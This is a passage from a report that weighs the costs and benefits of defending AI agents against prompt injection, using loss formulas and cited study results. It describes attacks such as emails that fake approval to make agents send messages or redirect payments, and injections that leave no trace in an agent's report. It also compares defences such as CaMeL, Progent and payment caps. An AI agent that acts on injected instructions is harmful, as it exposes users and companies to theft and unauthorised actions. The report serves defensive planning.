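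Demonstrated attacks on AI agents still far outnumber attacks that have caused losses. The method used against Cline succeeded tens of thousands of times in competitions, but that attack is the only real case, and it did little lasting damage.

Most reports of real attempts come from companies that sell protection, including Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Forcepoint. These companies have a reason to look hard for attacks and describe them dramatically, and a confirmed theft would be excellent advertising. That they name so few victims therefore suggests that successful thefts are rare. AI developers, by contrast, have a reason to play down the threat when they publish injection rates. The scan by Khodayari and colleagues, which has no obvious commercial interest behind it, also found very little theft.

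Victims may have failed to notice attacks. This is more plausible for agents than for most software, because most of the successful attacks in the later competition left no trace in the agent's reply. A user whose assistant hid an email about a deadline would probably blame the assistant or himself. So there could easily be many small losses that nobody has traced to an injection. Large thefts from company bank accounts are much less likely to have gone unnoticed, because they tend to show up in somebody's accounts.

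Losses have also been low partly because of how companies have used agents so far. An injection can't cause a payment if the agent has no way to pay, and Google points out that compromised AI systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. If it is right, the record up to 2026 will understate the danger to a company that gives its agents more authority in 2027, even if the models become harder to fool.

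## Does autonomy make neglect irrational?

An AI agent reads more, does more and gets less supervision than a spam filter or a fraud model. A company's expected loss per year from attacks on an agent is roughly

N × k × h × s × (1 − d) × H,

where N is the number of tasks the agent does in a year, k the number of outside items (such as emails and web pages) it reads per task, h the share of those items that contain an attack, s the share of attacks that succeed, d the chance that a person notices in time, and H the damage if nobody does.

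Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year and reads 50 items for each. One item in a million is hostile, 5% of attacks succeed, a person catches half of the successful ones, and each one missed costs $20,000. The expected loss is $250 a year. If the company then lets the agent read ten times as much and stops checking its work, the expected loss rises to $5,000 a year, because the extra reading multiplies it by ten and the lack of checking doubles it.

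### What autonomy changes

People attack more when attacks are easier to carry out, which raises h. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who learned only whether each attempt had worked. After six rounds per target, the attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, compared with 23.1% for the best earlier automated attack. The new attacks also got past a filter 28% of the time, though that filter had blocked every attack in the standard test. The attacks would succeed less often against a good agent bought today, but the attacker needed very little access.

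Delegation raises s as well as k. In the same study, a standard attack on the undefended agent succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let the content determine the agent's actions, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. With more precise requests, the rate was between 43% and 64%.

The damage, H, depends on what the agent can reach. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools and data sources while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. A company therefore can't predict everything a hijacked agent might do, but it can list the accounts and tools the agent has access to, which set the limit on the damage.

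People are also less likely to notice an attack on an agent. Someone who asks a chatbot a question reads the answer, but someone who gives an agent hours of work may read only the final report. In the latest public competition, most successful attacks left no trace in the agent's final report.

One attack can reach many systems. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) took emails that had fooled Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried them unchanged on other models. They worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. This makes losses arrive together, so a company with 1,000 copies of an agent might lose money through many of them on the same day. Such a company could sensibly pay more than its expected loss for protection.

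Only s has clearly moved in the defender's favour, because the best current models resist most injections.

### The break-even point for an agent

In the cost model by Raff and colleagues, the loss of accuracy worth accepting depends heavily on how much an attack costs compared with an ordinary error. For a 95% accurate model that faces one attack in 10,000 inputs, the acceptable loss rises from about 0.94 percentage points to about 48 if an attack costs 10,000 times as much as an ordinary error instead of 100 times. A company could cause such a rise without changing its model, by letting an assistant that drafts replies also make payments. An ordinary error might cost $1 in wasted time, while an attack might cost $100 if it produces a misleading draft and $10,000 if it produces a fraudulent transfer.

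This overstates the case for defence, because Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If only 5% succeed, the 48 points fall to about 4.5. Switching to a more resistant model can therefore make other defences less worthwhile.

The formula also fits agents only loosely, because it describes a model that receives one input and gives one answer. An agent that takes 20 steps per task, gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will complete about 82% of its tasks. A defence that lowers accuracy on each step by half a percentage point would reduce this to about 74%. However, a defended agent that refuses a task does less harm than one that gives a wrong answer, because a person can still do the work.

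It is better to count whole tasks. A defence that stops practically all attacks is worth buying when

p × s × H > z × v + c,

where p is the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, z the share of honest tasks that the defence prevents the agent from completing, v the cost of having a person do one of them, and c the extra running cost per task.

An agent that pays invoices might face an attack in 0.01% of tasks (p), with a 10% chance that the attack succeeds (s), a $20,000 loss if it does (H) and $2 of value from each completed task (v). Its expected loss from attacks is then 20 cents per task. *Trident* (2026) presents a defence that let almost no attacks through on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. With GPT-4.1, the defence lowered task completion by 14.5 percentage points and cost an extra 11 cents per task. For the invoice agent,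 the same drop in completion would lose 29 cents of value per task, bringing the total cost to about 40 cents. The company should therefore buy the defence only if it expects an attack in more than about one task in 5,000.

### Will agents always be vulnerable?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that agents can't become safe just by learning to separate data from instructions. Suppose an email asks an assistant to arrange a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no disguised command. The right action depends on whether the approval is real, and the assistant can't determine that from the email.

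The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker has invented it. The agent must therefore act with the same probability, q, in both. It carries out the attacker's request with probability q and refuses the legitimate one with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A more capable model can't do better, because it still has no information that distinguishes the two situations.

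They also tested an email assistant whose user had authorised only read-only tasks, such as writing a summary. An automated attacker tried to make it send an email by faking the user's permission, and eventually succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Two of Meta's injection detectors were little better than chance at distinguishing emails that claimed false authority from ordinary ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama trained to resist injections and so the nearest equivalent to a robust model. It sent an unauthorised reply to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the original Llama.

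The attacker in these experiments knew the assistant's instructions and had up to 45 attempts per scenario. Most criminals would know less and have fewer attempts. The proof also applies only when the agent can't check the claim, and the authors acknowledge that such cases may not always exist. If the assistant can look up the approval in the company's expense system, the two situations no longer look the same.

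A human clerk who receives a forged approval has the same problem, and companies deal with it by requiring a second signature for large amounts. The argument is a good reason not to rely on an agent's judgement alone for anything expensive, but it doesn't show that companies can't use agents safely.

### Limiting what the agent can do

The opposing case relies on limiting the damage when attackers fool the model, as they sometimes will. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs meant to prevent untrusted text from triggering any harmful action once an agent has read it.

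| Pattern | How it works | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any task not on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its actions before it reads outside content | Plans that depend on the content |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models read one document each and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide up this way |
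| Dual model | One model plans without reading outside content, and another reads it but has no tools | Plans that need the full text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the outside content | Changes of plan that the program didn't foresee |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Replies that reflect details of the request |

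These patterns suit narrow jobs. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, a fixed plan prevents a malicious calendar entry from redirecting the email, though the entry could still change the email's wording. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever a supplier's email requests, the assistant can't fix its plan before reading the email.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested a looser defence called Progent, in which a language model writes a list of permitted actions for each task and ordinary code enforces it. On a small open model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a model. An attack written to get around Progent did no better, although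 the researchers tried only one design.

Progent's effects differed greatly between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. In simulated banking, it cut attack success from 19.0% to 1.9% without changing task completion. In office tasks, no attack had succeeded even without Progent, and adding it roughly halved task completion. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds defences of this kind, so they had little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks.

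Progent also does worse when the content has to shape the plan, because the model that updates the permissions reads that content. *Trident* tested it on such tasks and found that attacks succeeded between 7.0% and 41.8% of the time when the user approved every update. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested Progent with 15 open models, most of them small, and attacks got through on 14.

CaMeL is stricter. A model writes a program from the user's request before the agent reads anything, and the system tracks where each piece of data came from. It stopped almost every attack in each test below, but the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed under attack varied widely.

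| Source | Agent's model | Undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers, cited by Narisetty and colleagues | OpenAI's o3 | 84% | 77% |
| *Trident* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 50.8% |
| *Trident* | GPT-4.1 | 56.9% | 46.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Average of 15 open models | 50.2% | 27.2% |

The same defence therefore reduces task completion by 7 to 36 points. *SecureClaw* (2026), another comparison, found that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent completed 59 but let 3.8% of attacks succeed. A company can't rely on a published figure for this loss and has to test the defence on its own tasks with its own model.

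CaMeL completed fewer than 10% of the tasks whose plans depend on untrusted content. The defence in *Trident* completed 54% to 74% of these tasks under attack. It uses three models: one plans without seeing untrusted text, one reads that text but has no permissions, and one writes the rules from trusted information only. Ordinary code checks every step, and the system asks the user about actions the rules don't cover. Each task cost 10 to 24 cents, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 cents for an undefended agent.

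No attack on these tasks succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. If the user approved everything, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded. Real users will fall between these extremes, probably closer to approving everything than the test suggests. The system asked for approval about once per task, and a request showed the attacker's action in only 6.7% of attacked runs. If one real task in 10,000 contains an attack, a user would see about 150,000 harmless requests for every hostile one, and few people would still be reading them carefully. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions. Approval is more useful when the system rarely asks for it, for instance only when the agent wants to pay someone new.

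Some safeguards take almost no effort. In a test without an attacker, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads that mixed an authorised request with an unauthorised one. GPT-5.2 sent an unauthorised email to an outsider in 65% of cases, but in 12% when the user's instructions said that outside communication needed approval. The same instruction reduced the rate to zero for the two other models.

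### Three deployments

The table applies the task formula to three hypothetical agents, assuming that one task in 10,000 contains an attack and that 10% of attacks succeed. The last column shows the largest share of tasks worth losing for complete protection, ignoring running costs.

| Agent | Loss per successful attack | Expected loss per task | Value of a task | Tasks worth losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
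| Read-only review summariser | $50 | 0.05 cents | 20 cents | 0.25% |
| Coding agent with credentials | $100,000 | $1 | $40 | 2.5% |
| Agent that makes payments | $20,000 | 20 cents | $2 | 10% |

A shop that uses a read-only tool to summarise product reviews can reasonably do nothing specific about prompt injection. A hostile review could distort the summary, but so could an ordinary dishonest one. If the shop wants more protection, it can have the model process each review separately, so that a review affects only its own product. The shop should still check that the tool really is read-only. If the tool can see private data and its answers can include external links or images, an attacker may be able to extract that data.

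Leaving a coding agent with credentials undefended is not reasonable, as the theft of Cline's publishing credentials showed. But the strictest defence would probably make the agent too much less useful. The agent would see only a formal description of outside code, without explanations or examples, and would surely fail at more than 2.5% of its tasks. Asking the programmer to approve each sensitive step is tiresome, and it is unreliable because an attacker has many ways to hide a harmful change in code.

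Ordinary security is a better investment. The company can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it short-lived credentials that can't publish software, and have a person review its code before release. If these measures cut the loss from $100,000 to $5,000 but sacrifice 1% of tasks, they save 95 cents per task and cost 40 cents.

**An agent that makes payments** needs specific defences, but the most valuable ones are simple. *Trident* gives the example of a caterer's invoice to which an attacker has added new bank details. The agent may make only one payment, of at most $5,000, to an account in the company's own supplier records, so the attacker's account number is useless. The attacker could still influence which listed supplier gets paid and how much. The rules must also limit the total, since several payments that are each under a limit can together exceed it.

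A company can enforce such rules in its payment software without redesigning the agent. A $5,000 cap on the total would reduce the expected loss in the table from 20 cents to 5 cents per task, which makes it hard to justify another 40 cents for the full defence. That defence makes more sense for an agent that must handle large sums or pay unfamiliar suppliers.

Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among all AI security priorities. One member of the team co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, but the calculation in this report also suggests that these frameworks are important.

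### Can past attack rates guide these decisions?

The attack rate in these examples is invented because nobody has measured it. A company might instead estimate it from last year's record, which contains few losses, but that record mostly covers agents with fewer permissions than today's.

Rapid growth in the number of agents also makes the rate of incidents per agent look too low. Suppose the number of agents doubles every six months and victims take six months to discover and report an attack. Then the incidents known today happened when there were half as many agents, so dividing them by today's number of agents gives half the true rate.

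Shared weaknesses make a record without attacks even less reassuring. If there is a 5% chance each year of an attack that hits a fifth of all agents, an agent's average chance of being hit is 1% a year. Yet there is a 77% chance that five years will pass with no such attack.

Past attacks can also overstate the danger of agents, since some worked on models that companies have since replaced. A company therefore can't estimate its current risk by simply adjusting the old rate upwards.

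This uncertainty hardly affects the case for a payment cap that has almost no drawbacks, since the cap is worth having at nearly any plausible attack rate. But a defence that blocks 15% of honest tasks is worth having only if attacks are fairly common, so a company can reasonably put it off while it tests its agent and records the injections the agent encounters.

### Has spending changed?

Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, reports on a survey of 500 American security executives by the research firm IANS. AI was the most popular use for additional money, named by 69%, but 55% had kept their budgets flat or cut them. Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, adds that security spending rose 5% overall, compared with 4% a year earlier.

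Much of the new money may go toward using AI for defence rather than protecting AI systems. Jones mentions AI-related spending on automating security operations and on improving identity and access management. Automation does little to protect a company's agents, but access management can help a good deal if the company applies it to them, because it limits what a hijacked agent can reach.

*Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* (Alspach, 2026) reports that in September Gary Brickhouse, head of security at the security firm GuidePoint, thought many organisations might not yet be providing more money to protect their use of AI. He expected increases from 2027, and his company would profit from those increases. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reports that large companies have significantly raised planned spending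 on monitoring how employees use AI. Such monitoring may stop staff from pasting secrets into a chatbot, but it won't necessarily stop an AI agent from following instructions in a hostile email.

The leading developers have worked on the problem, since they test new models against injections and the best models have become much harder to fool. There is weaker evidence that companies deploying agents have responded. Budgets may understate what these companies have done, though, because removing an agent's credential or capping its payments takes a few hours of staff time and wouldn't appear in a survey of security spending.
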